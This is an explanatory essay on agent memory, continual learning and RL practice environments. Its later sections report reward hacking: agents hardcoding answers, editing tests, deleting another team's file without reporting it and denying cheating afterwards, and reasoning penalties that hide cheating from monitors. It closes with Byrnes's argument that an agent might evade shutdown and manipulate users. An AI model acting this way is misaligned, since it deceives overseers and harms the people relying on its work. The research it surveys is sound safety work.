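Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) point out in *Learning What to Remember* that when an agent rewrites its memory and then does well, most of the benefit may come from what the memory already contained. One can measure the value of a revision by keeping both the old and new versions of the memory and comparing how well the same agent does with each.

Their method, Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO), makes this comparison for every rewrite. One model, the writer, reads a document in N pieces and updates the memory after each. A second model, the reader, uses the memory to extract information from a piece, and its weights stay fixed. If F(t, j) is the reader's score on piece j with the memory as it stood after rewrite t, the gain from that rewrite is

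MG(t) = Σⱼ [ F(t, j) − F(t − 1, j) ]

where j runs from the current piece to the last.

For example, suppose three pieces remain, and the reader would score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 on them with the old memory, but 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 after the rewrite. The rewrite makes no difference until the third piece, where it gains 0.6. Adding up the scores after the rewrite would credit it with 1.8, even though the reader would have scored 1.2 with the old memory.

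A rewrite also affects later rewrites, so the training adds up the gains from the current one to the end. Most terms cancel, which leaves

F(t, t) + F(t+1, t+1) + … + F(N, N) − Σⱼ F(t − 1, j)

The first part is the total score the reader actually obtains from here on. The last sum is the score it would have obtained if the old memory had never changed. The writer can't affect that sum, because the old memory was complete before the rewrite began, so subtracting it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. With an untrained writer, Tang and colleagues measured about 25% less variance, with a wide uncertainty range (6% to 43%).

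They trained Qwen3-8B, the writer, on machine-learning papers. The reader, Qwen3-14B, had to identify the methods, datasets and other items involved in each paper's results and group those that belonged together. In one paper, the first piece introduced a method called OHEM and the dataset used to test it. Three pieces later, the text mentioned OHEM and the software used to implement it, but not the dataset. The reader linked OHEM to the dataset when it had the memory, but to the software when it didn't.

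The scores below are F1, which combines how many of the reader's findings are correct with how many of the correct ones it finds.

| Memory | Average length in tokens | Items | Links between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Untrained writer | 202 | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| MemAgent, same reader | 64 | 50.9 | 24.9 |
| MGPO | 43 | 51.3 | 26.5 |

An untrained writer was worse than no memory. Training made the memory shorter and more useful, which suggests that the untrained writer was distracting the reader with irrelevant details. The lead over MemAgent is small, and MGPO had the advantage of targets for each piece of the document, while MemAgent learned from the document as a whole. A fairer comparison is with a version of MGPO that used the same targets but did not subtract the value of the old memory. That version did not consistently do better than no memory, so the subtraction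 seems to matter.

MGPO's requirements are easy to meet with documents. It needs known correct answers for the later pieces, and it must test old memories on all of them, which takes roughly N²/2 readings. The later pieces must also stay the same whatever the writer records. But if an agent moving accounts makes a different note, it may run a different command an hour later and face a different situation. Measuring the note's value would mean running the rest of the job twice, once with the note and once without it.

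### When an agent has the information and ignores it

Retrieving information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes agents that read a requirement early in a task and violate it later while fixing an unrelated bug. Other agents see a command fail and then try nearly the same one again. The information is often still in the context window, but it no longer affects what the agent does. The researchers call this behavioural state decay.

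Their remedy is a second agent that watches the first. After each step, this memory agent reads the last eight messages and updates a bank of facts, past attempts and open problems. It then either adds a short reminder to the first agent's next prompt or adds nothing. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status although the records showed an ordinary member. The first agent paid compensation based on the claim when it worked alone, but with the memory agent it received a reminder to rely on the records.

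The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested two models as the acting agent. They ran the agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0's command-line tasks and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

| Acting agent | Test | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
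| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Some of Sonnet's improvement probably comes from having a stronger model review its work. When Wu and colleagues removed the memory bank and let Opus give advice based only on recent messages, Sonnet still reached 60.8% on τ²-Bench. The results with Opus in both roles better measure what memory adds, and in that setup the gain on Terminal-Bench was two tasks out of 85.

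When Sonnet saw the entire memory bank at every step, it scored 58.6%, compared with 61.2% when it received selected reminders in the same set of experiments. This is the study's most direct evidence that a model can fail to use information it can see, but the difference is about seven conversations out of 278, so it supports the idea without proving it. Withholding reminders at some steps made even less difference, since an agent that received one at every step scored 61.5%.

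Reinforcement learning can also train the model that provides the reminders. The Meta team used Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent for a larger Qwen model whose weights stayed fixed. On a set of terminal tasks, the average reward was 0.709 without memory and fell to 0.693 with the untrained memory agent. Training the agent to imitate good examples raised it to 0.720, and GRPO raised it to 0.734. Each task gave only one result for many memory decisions, so the team concentrated the training on the turns most likely to have affected the outcome.

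The wording of a memory can matter as much as its timing. *Decision Context* (2026) tests whether agents apply past corrections to new situations. Agents using mem0 and Zep, two widely used memory products, did so 12% and 15% of the time. With the paper's own system, which rewrites past corrections as direct rules, the rate was 95%. The same team designed the test, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere. Still, an agent that retrieves "always export refunds separately" doesn't have to work out what to do, as it would if it retrieved "the March export omitted refunds."

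Another option is to train the agent that reads the notes. Engram, a company that develops memory for AI agents, gave models a fixed set of notes and trained them with GRPO to answer questions about a large collection of files (*Learning in a world of notes*, 2026). One collection held about 100 million tokens of emails, memos and contracts from a fictional law firm. Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points with the same notes. The improvement lasted after other agents had made 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, so the models had learned how to use notes, not just what these ones contained. However, Engram didn't train the separate agent that wrote the notes, and the trained model still has to find and read the right note each time it needs a fact.

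## Writing experience into the weights

Developers can train an agent's network on what happened while people were using the agent, instead of keeping that experience in notes. What the network learns then affects later answers without taking up space in the context window.

Many researchers use "continual learning" to mean writing experience into a model's weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a frozen model reasoning over a temporary context doesn't qualify, because the system never changes. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, defines the term more broadly, as any way for a deployed model to keep using new information.

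### How an update from use works

The training resembles training before a model's release, but the data come from real use. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells such a service, gives the example of a customer support model. When an employee edits a suggested reply, the edit becomes a preference signal, much like a ranking in RLHF. A reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. The developer trains on these signals, tests the new version on recent traffic and a fixed set of checks, and releases it in stages.

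Retraining a whole network for every customer would be expensive, so developers often train a small add-on called an adapter. In the usual design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W stays fixed and the model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training changes only B and A, and removing them restores the original model.

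### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

A network's skills share the same weights, so training on one task changes how the model does others. Suppose a training step of size η reduces the loss on a new task. The loss on an old task then changes by about

−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where each ∇L lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. In a network with two weights, let the lists be (3, 1) for the old task and (−2, 1) for the new one. Their product is −5, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.05. Nothing in the new data pushes back, and thousands of such steps can destroy the old skill.

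Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces it to a 1989 result by McCloskey and Cohen. The standard remedy is rehearsal, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. If the old examples are no longer available, the model can write substitutes. But rehearsal can't protect a skill that nobody thought to include.

Another approach keeps new lessons separate. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) trains lessons from an agent's own failures and collects them in a library. With three lessons in the library, the agent's success rate on GAIA, a 165-task test for general assistants, rose from 36.4% to 52.7%.

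### Many users and their private data

One model may serve millions of people whose needs conflict. If one firm writes the day first in its dates and another writes the month first, an update that helps the first firm can hurt the second. A separate adapter or learned memory for each customer avoids the conflict. *RPMem* (2026) carries a learned memory of a user from one session to the next, and it was 25 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of histories. But Lambert notes in Interconnects that economies of scale push the largest laboratories towards a few models for many users.

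Shared weights also make privacy harder to protect. If a model trains on a firm's accounts, it might reveal a salary or a supplier's name when another customer asks a question. Removing one customer's influence from a trained network on request is also harder than deleting a stored note.

Feedback from users can also make a model drift. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, each update makes the model more agreeable, and the next round of feedback comes from conversations with the updated model. Datawizz lists drift, noisy signals and overfitting to recent traffic among the known failures of such systems.

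Lambert objects to the product even if the training works. He argues that the closest existing systems are feeds such as TikTok's, which can learn a person's interests within minutes. A language model would be a much stronger optimiser, working inside private conversations and owned by a company with its own interests. On the current path, he would rather companies did not offer it to the public at all. He is more comfortable with a chatbot that looks up past conversations, or with a model that learns on the user's own device.

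### The case for changing the weights

In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues for weight updates. He says the most valuable data appear only in deployment, where a model encounters an organisation's real work and makes its characteristic mistakes. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for users, which does nothing to improve the models. He thinks practice environments can't replace deployment data, because nobody can replay an election or a court case thousands of times.

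He also argues that compression helps a model generalise. A context window preserves experience almost word for word, whereas training has to fit it into a fixed number of weights, which favours general patterns over individual details. After fifty exports, for example, a log would contain fifty separate failures, while a trained model might have learned that the accounting software drops every negative amount.

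A model could also read those fifty failures and write the rule down, so the benefits of compression don't by themselves show that the lesson belongs in the weights. Patel argues that some skills are hard to write down. In his analogy, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a teacher sends a saxophone student away at the first mistake, then writes instructions for the next student, who has to play after only reading them. Rewriting the instructions would never produce a good player. Mowshowitz accepts that notes and small adapters won't allow radical changes, but thinks they can handle much of the preference learning that Patel wants.

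Sutton would go further and replace the language model. According to the summary of his 2025 argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast, learning on the job requires a new architecture, and an agent with one would need no special training phase. He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they start from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction.

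Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can go on learning. The published tests used networks far smaller than today's language models, so the evidence does not justify that much confidence.

### The case for a longer context

If a model could keep years of work in its context window, it might learn a job without any change to its weights. To estimate how much context that would take, Epoch AI considered a recording of a computer screen at two images per second and 250 tokens per image, which uses 500 tokens per second.

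| Context window | Screen recording it can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours |
| 10 billion tokens | 231 days, day and night |

The last figure amounts to nearly 700 eight-hour working days. Text is far more compact. Epoch AI assumes that a worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which adds 45,000 words, or about 60,000 tokens. The total, rounded up to 100,000 tokens a day, comes to roughly 36 million tokens a year. Patel mentions that new employees often take six months to become useful, which on this estimate is only 18 million tokens.

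Epoch AI put the growth of context windows at 30-fold per year. At that rate, going from 1 million to 10 billion tokens would take less than three years. But Epoch AI acknowledges that models can become incoherent long before the window is full. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, some models strayed from the task and lost large sums. Long windows can also be too expensive to run, which is why Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window.

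Storing experience as text doesn't remove the conflict between old and new lessons either. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that old and new experiences compete for a limited context window when an agent retrieves them.

### Comparing context and weights directly

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. In each environment, the agent received related tasks one after another and made 16 attempts at a time. The score counted only the first 16 attempts at each task, made before the agent had learned anything from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

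The context method gave the agent records of earlier attempts. The weight methods used either GRPO or self-distillation to train a rank-32 adapter that persisted from task to task. In self-distillation, the model learns to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one.

| What changes between tasks | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
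| Weights, by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights, by GRPO | 37.0% |
| Context, best version | 49.4% |
| The same context, plus GRPO | 51.6% |

Context alone worked much better than GRPO alone, and combining them brought a small further gain. Agents that could see past attempts increasingly submitted database code without running a single test query. GRPO seems to have corrected this, as agents trained with it went back to running test queries first.

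Training on experience can also do harm. Self-distillation lowered success on the app tasks from 57.7% to 44.8%. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a model given a solution has less need to explore, so imitating its predictions may teach the agent to skip steps it still needs.

The experiment doesn't settle the dispute with Patel, because each sequence had only 21 to 44 tasks, far less than months of work. Results also vary by task. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a deployed agent's weights from its experience. On an adversarial instruction-following task, these updates worked better than relying on context.

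### Measuring whether agents learn from experience

A high score late in a sequence may only mean that the later tasks were easy. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The normalised gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

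A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context did best, at 25.4%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history in context but 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much. The memory product Mem0 did about as well as the full history, at 20.2%. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights.

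Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examine how the choice of tasks affects such measurements. They build sequences in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and compare them with ordinary sequences that offer no such guarantee. According to *Agent Plasticity* (2026), AgentCL measures three things:

- **Plasticity** is how much an agent gains from new experience.
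- **Stability** is how reliably it can go on reusing experience without being misled by it.
- **Generalisation** is whether experience helps on tasks outside the sequence.

Good and bad memory designs performed almost the same on the ordinary sequences but differed clearly in plasticity on the controlled ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A test that strings unrelated tasks together may therefore miss real learning. Like Asawa and colleagues, Shu and colleagues tested only memories outside the weights.

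### Training agents without resets

Most reinforcement learning gives an agent a clean environment for every episode, but a deployed agent works among the files and mistakes left by earlier tasks. Romain Froger and colleagues study this difference in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*. They turned two existing tests, GAIA2 (everyday applications such as email) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), into continuous sessions. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that agents which did well on single tasks became less reliable as history, files and errors built up.

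Their remedy, sequential reinforcement learning, trains on whole sequences of tasks. An agent that leaves a mess in the first task may earn less reward on the third, so the training can discourage the mess. Voss reports that the benefit carried over to new kinds of task without further training, but gives no success rates, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

*CRONOS* (2026) reports results for a similar idea in robotics. Researchers trained robot policies either with ordinary episodes or with fewer resets, then gave them four tasks in a row. Policies trained either way did about equally well on the first task. On the second, the OpenVLA policy succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets and 26% after ordinary training, and the relative gap was wider by the fourth.

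Accumulated experience hurt the agents in Froger's tests but helped those of Mirtaheri and colleagues. The quality of what accumulates may explain the difference. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, resetting the environment partway through helped agents whose earlier work was poor and hurt those whose earlier work was good. Mirtaheri and colleagues also gave every attempt a fresh copy of the environment, so their agents kept the lessons from earlier attempts but not the changes those attempts had made to the environment.

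Training on sequences of episodes can also teach a model to learn better from its context. Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2026) alternate episodes in which the model solves a task with episodes in which it updates its notes about the environment, and train on the whole sequence. The weights then store a general skill for learning from experience, while facts about a particular workplace stay in the notes, so a shared model doesn't have to be trained on each customer's data.

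### What laboratories have disclosed

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that the ideal would be a technique that "actually changes the model over time", but that it "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He called Google's Personal Intelligence feature "baby steps" towards it and wanted something deeper than placing a user's data in the context window.

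People at Anthropic have sounded more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was easier than it seemed, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. As of early December 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has publicly described a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as people use it, though what they have tried internally is unknown.

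Most of the methods that companies do describe leave the weights unchanged. In August 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* observed that continual learning still consisted of inserting text files into an agent's context, and presented nightly weight updates as a vision for the future. According to Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, Microsoft is adding a memory of successful procedures to its agent infrastructure. Google's Dream-RSI turns records of past searches for solutions into a simulator in which agents can test new search strategies without repeating the work.

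Cursor comes closest to an exception. Its online reinforcement learning has fresh training data one and a half to two hours after a model is released. Lambert expected developers across the industry to do something similar by taking a model from the middle of a long training run, adding preference and safety training, and releasing it. He counts this as more frequent releases rather than true continual learning. Everyone receives the same new version, which may have learned what many users have in common but is unlikely to have learned details specific to one firm, such as the refunds missing from its March export.

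## Practice environments and rewards that can be gamed

Reinforcement learning requires an environment for the agent to practise in and a way to score its attempts. In chess, the rules supply both. For most other tasks, someone has to build them, and the agent can learn to exploit any gap between the score and the task's real purpose.

### What an environment contains

Suppose an accounting program's monthly export leaves out refunds. To turn this missing feature into a practice task for a coding agent, a developer needs five things:

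- **A starting state.** This is a copy of the program's code without the feature, inside a container (a sealed-off software system that can't affect anything outside it).
- **Tools.** The agent can read and edit files, run commands and start the program.
- **A task.** The instruction might be to include refunds in the monthly export.
- **A checker.** Tests compare the new export with a correct one, and older tests confirm that the rest of the program still works. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
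- **A reset.** After each attempt, the system deletes the container and starts a new one from the same copy.

An Nvidia guide to training agents recommends starting with a simple pass-or-fail reward. It advises developers to run the checker on 50 to 100 of the model's attempts before training and compare the scores with their own judgement.

Software projects are a convenient source of such tasks because they record past changes. A developer can undo a change and use the original programmers' tests for it as the checker.

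### Checkable tasks and replayable tasks

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why AI has been slower to learn to operate ordinary computer applications than to write code, even though it is easy to check results such as whether an item was ordered. He answers that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point.

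| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can thousands of agents repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, with tests | Yes, each in its own container |
| Buying an item online | Yes, from the order | Only on a copy of the shop |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Building a business | Roughly, after years | No |

Agents need to repeat tasks many times because current training methods yield so little information per attempt that detecting a slightly better action can take more than a thousand attempts. An agent can't argue the same case a thousand times before the same judge, and Patel expects that Amazon would detect and block agents practicing on its real site.

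Patel acknowledges that progress in computer use has also been slow because pretraining data includes much less good visual material than text, and because video fills the context window quickly. So this slow progress doesn't prove that poor replayability is the main obstacle, but the argument about court cases and businesses doesn't depend on that example.

Developers can build copies of shops, email programs and office applications, though Patel says this takes a lot of labour. He expects AI to get much better at using computers once it can build accurate copies by itself. Rebuilding a complicated application is also good practice for a coding agent.

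Developers can copy an online shop by reproducing only its software. To copy a trial, they would also have to simulate the judge, the witnesses and an opponent who adapts. An agent might then learn to persuade the simulated judge rather than a real one. Simulators learned from recorded data have the same weakness where there are few records.

Another of Patel's examples, market trading, seems less hopeless. An agent can replay old prices as long as its trades are too small to have moved them, just as agents in KellyBench bet on a football season that their bets could not affect. But there is only one history to replay, and an agent that trains on it repeatedly may memorise it.

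### Will practice carry over?

Developers might not need an environment for every job. According to Patel, the large laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague goal for weeks. An agent with those skills could learn a new business from information in its context window.

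He doubts that the skills carry over that far. He cites Amodei's remark that models may get worse when they handle longer contexts than they were trained on, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues are evidence against his view, since reasoning models trained largely on short problems stayed accurate over many turns. But the task in those experiments, adding numbers for a hundred turns, is much closer to a mathematics problem than running a company is. The losses in KellyBench also suggest that skill at coding doesn't transfer fully to open-ended work.

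### How much practice developers provide

Nvidia gives unusually specific figures for the training of its open model Nemotron 3 Super. The company used 21 checkers and 37 datasets, and the model made about 1.2 million attempts, an average of roughly 32,000 per dataset.

R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers, and Silver and Sutton credit AlphaProof with a hundred million proofs. Both totals are larger than that of Nvidia's programme, but they came from a narrower range of tasks. Each attempt was also a single answer or proof, whereas an attempt in Nvidia's programme can involve many tool calls.

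The largest American laboratories publish little about their environments, but they could afford a great many. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) calculated that $1 billion, about a twentieth of what a large AI company might spend in a year, would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. About an hour of a software engineer's time costs $100.

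Redwood Research did not expect this spending to cause a sudden jump in ability, because better environments had probably already contributed to progress in 2024 and 2025. It also guessed that AI might need about three more years to build high-quality environments mostly on its own, but expected AI to help people build them much sooner. That help makes environments cheaper, but it also means fewer people examine each checker.

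### How a policy learns to game a checker

A checker tests for something that usually accompanies success. Training makes any behavior that passes the check more likely, including behavior the developer did not intend. Researchers call passing the check in an unintended way *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

In the accounting example, suppose the tests run the export on the records for March and expect a total of 41,350. An agent would get a reward of 1 for writing a function that handles refunds correctly, but also for writing one that returns 41,350 whenever the month is March, or for editing the test so that it always passes.

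Training reinforces cheating most on hard tasks. If an agent makes eight attempts and only a cheat passes, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure −0.38. The update therefore makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely. On an easier task with several honest successes, the same cheat would get a much smaller advantage.

Developers who select questions that a model gets right only some of the time can also end up selecting faulty tasks. If an error in a test makes every honest solution fail, a model that passes by cheating in two attempts out of eight has a success rate of 25%, so the task looks suitably difficult.

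*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. The researchers tried to detect cheating with tests hidden from the agents, a language model judge, and checks for changes to the test files. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

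*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which the paper says can be unreliable. The method gives firm evidence about the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

Longer tasks offer more kinds of shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with several tool calls, where an agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data or tamper with the scoring functions. In the accounts job, an agent that is supposed to compare the old and new totals might instead copy one into the other.

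### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

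iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that a very capable agent need not cheat often, but it doesn't show how the two companies achieved this. They may have fixed their training environments or added later training that discourages cheating.

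Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, attributes cheating largely to training that rewards a model for passing a check. It wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 opportunities, each with the same independent risk, a rate of 0.8% would give a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and a rate of 4.1% would give a chance above 98%. Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to provide them, but an agent may also behave better when it recognises a test.

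Earlier in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating had cheated. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits, and using any banned shortcut counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. Most of the models would not admit wrongdoing afterwards. The two tests are too different to show how much OpenAI's models improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

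### When a penalty hides the cheating

Reasoning models often write openly that they are about to take a shortcut. Penalising them for saying so can make silent cheating the highest-scoring option. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and reasoning that mentions a cheat loses half a point. An honest failure then scores 0, an open cheat 0.5 and a silent cheat 1.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

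If actual cheating rose in line with those signs, every 100 cheats at the start became 126 by the end. Silent cheats rose from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the training by the model's words would have concluded that cheating fell by more than half. When Google hid the reasoning from the scoring in a comparable run, talk about cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence.

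*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company uses its monitors to find weak points in training environments and repair them, but avoids training models directly against the monitors. Repairing an environment removes the reward for cheating, which would remain if Google only penalised the model's reasoning.

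In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe research at the data company Scale that trained models to admit their shortcuts. The researchers put hints in the prompts, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and rewarded the hinted answer even when it was wrong. Ordinary models learned to follow the hints and argued for the wrong answer without mentioning the hints. Models that had first learned to acknowledge such hints still exploited them, but almost always said so, which could let a developer find and fix the faulty reward. The method worked on one type of shortcut and may not cover others.

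### Rubrics and AI judges

Much valuable work has no test that a program can run. If a firm asks whether it should replace its accounting software, several different recommendations could be good. Developers can write a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model mark the answer against it. The reward is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion and cᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for this memo might give 3 points for using the firm's own figures, 3 for identifying the risk to refunds, 2 for a clear recommendation and 1 for staying within two pages. A memo that does everything except identify the risk scores 6 out of 9, or 0.67.

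A rubric is easier to apply consistently than a single question about whether the memo is good. It also gives partial credit, so GRPO can learn from a group in which no answer is fully satisfactory. But an agent can learn to satisfy each criterion with as little substance as possible, for instance by adding a sentence that names the refund risk without examining it. The criteria also leave things out, so a memo could score full marks and still recommend software that the firm can't afford.

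The same problem affects rewards for partial progress. Nvidia's example for a coding agent gives 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of a test and 1 for finishing, and subtracts 1 for an unsafe action. Nvidia warns that too many such rewards can teach a model to optimise for the checklist instead of the task. If the program gave 0.2 for every valid intermediate file, an agent could get as much reward from five useless files as from finishing.

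Using an AI judge adds its own weaknesses. Karpathy describes a judge that gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh". That failure was obvious, but a bias towards long or confident answers would be much harder to notice. Siegel and Turpin compare the problem to a student writing what an opinionated professor wants to hear.

Judges seem safest when they are used alongside an exact check. A judge that looks for clear cheating in code that has passed its tests can only take a reward away, so a model gains nothing by fooling it unless the code also passes. The reward for the memo depends entirely on the judge's opinion, so a model can earn it just by fooling the judge.

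### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Silver and Sutton propose to replace opinions with measurements. They argue that an agent connected to the world would have plenty of signals to learn from, such as costs, error rates, sales, exam results and energy use. No single signal captures what a user wants, so a neural network would combine them into a reward that depends on the user's goal. A simplified version is a weighted sum,

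r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a measurement and each w is its weight. If the goal is to get fitter, the measurements might be steps taken, hours of sleep and resting heart rate.

Learning then happens at two levels. The agent changes its behaviour to increase r, and the system changes the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. For example, the system might give steps most of the weight at first, so the agent recommends longer and longer walks. When the user reports exhaustion, the system moves weight from steps to sleep, and the agent starts recommending rest.

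The user needs to give feedback only occasionally, while the measurements provide a reward continuously. Unlike RLHF ratings, the feedback is also about results the user has experienced. For the accounts job, the measurements might include how many corrections a bookkeeper makes after the migration, and the user might give feedback when the tax report is due.

Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit, since a reward that turns out to be wrong can be changed in response to people's concern before it does much harm. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set for one another when someone games those goals. They accept that, as with human goals, this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

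### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but argues that the reward proposed in “The Era of Experience” would make it dangerous. Byrnes researches how to give such agents safe motives.

He first argues that an agent can game each measurement. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If its reward depends on a Spanish exam in five years, it could bribe the examiner. It might also gather money and computing power in the meantime, since these help with almost any goal.

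User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can game that measurement too. An agent rewarded for signs of a user's happiness has a reason to pressure or manipulate the user into showing them. Byrnes thinks that changing how much each measurement counts toward the reward won't help either if every available combination rewards dangerous behaviour.

Silver and Sutton would presumably reply that people can correct a bad reward as soon as they notice it. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system told to make paperclips would change course once it began to cause people distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research was still needed.

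Byrnes accepts that developers can correct agents by trial and error today. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if necessary and change the reward. But an agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to its goal and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody could stop it. Trial and error would then fail when mistakes were most serious.

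He also considers giving the agent only short-term rewards, such as fitness over the next hour. This agent has less reason to seize control, but it loses the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

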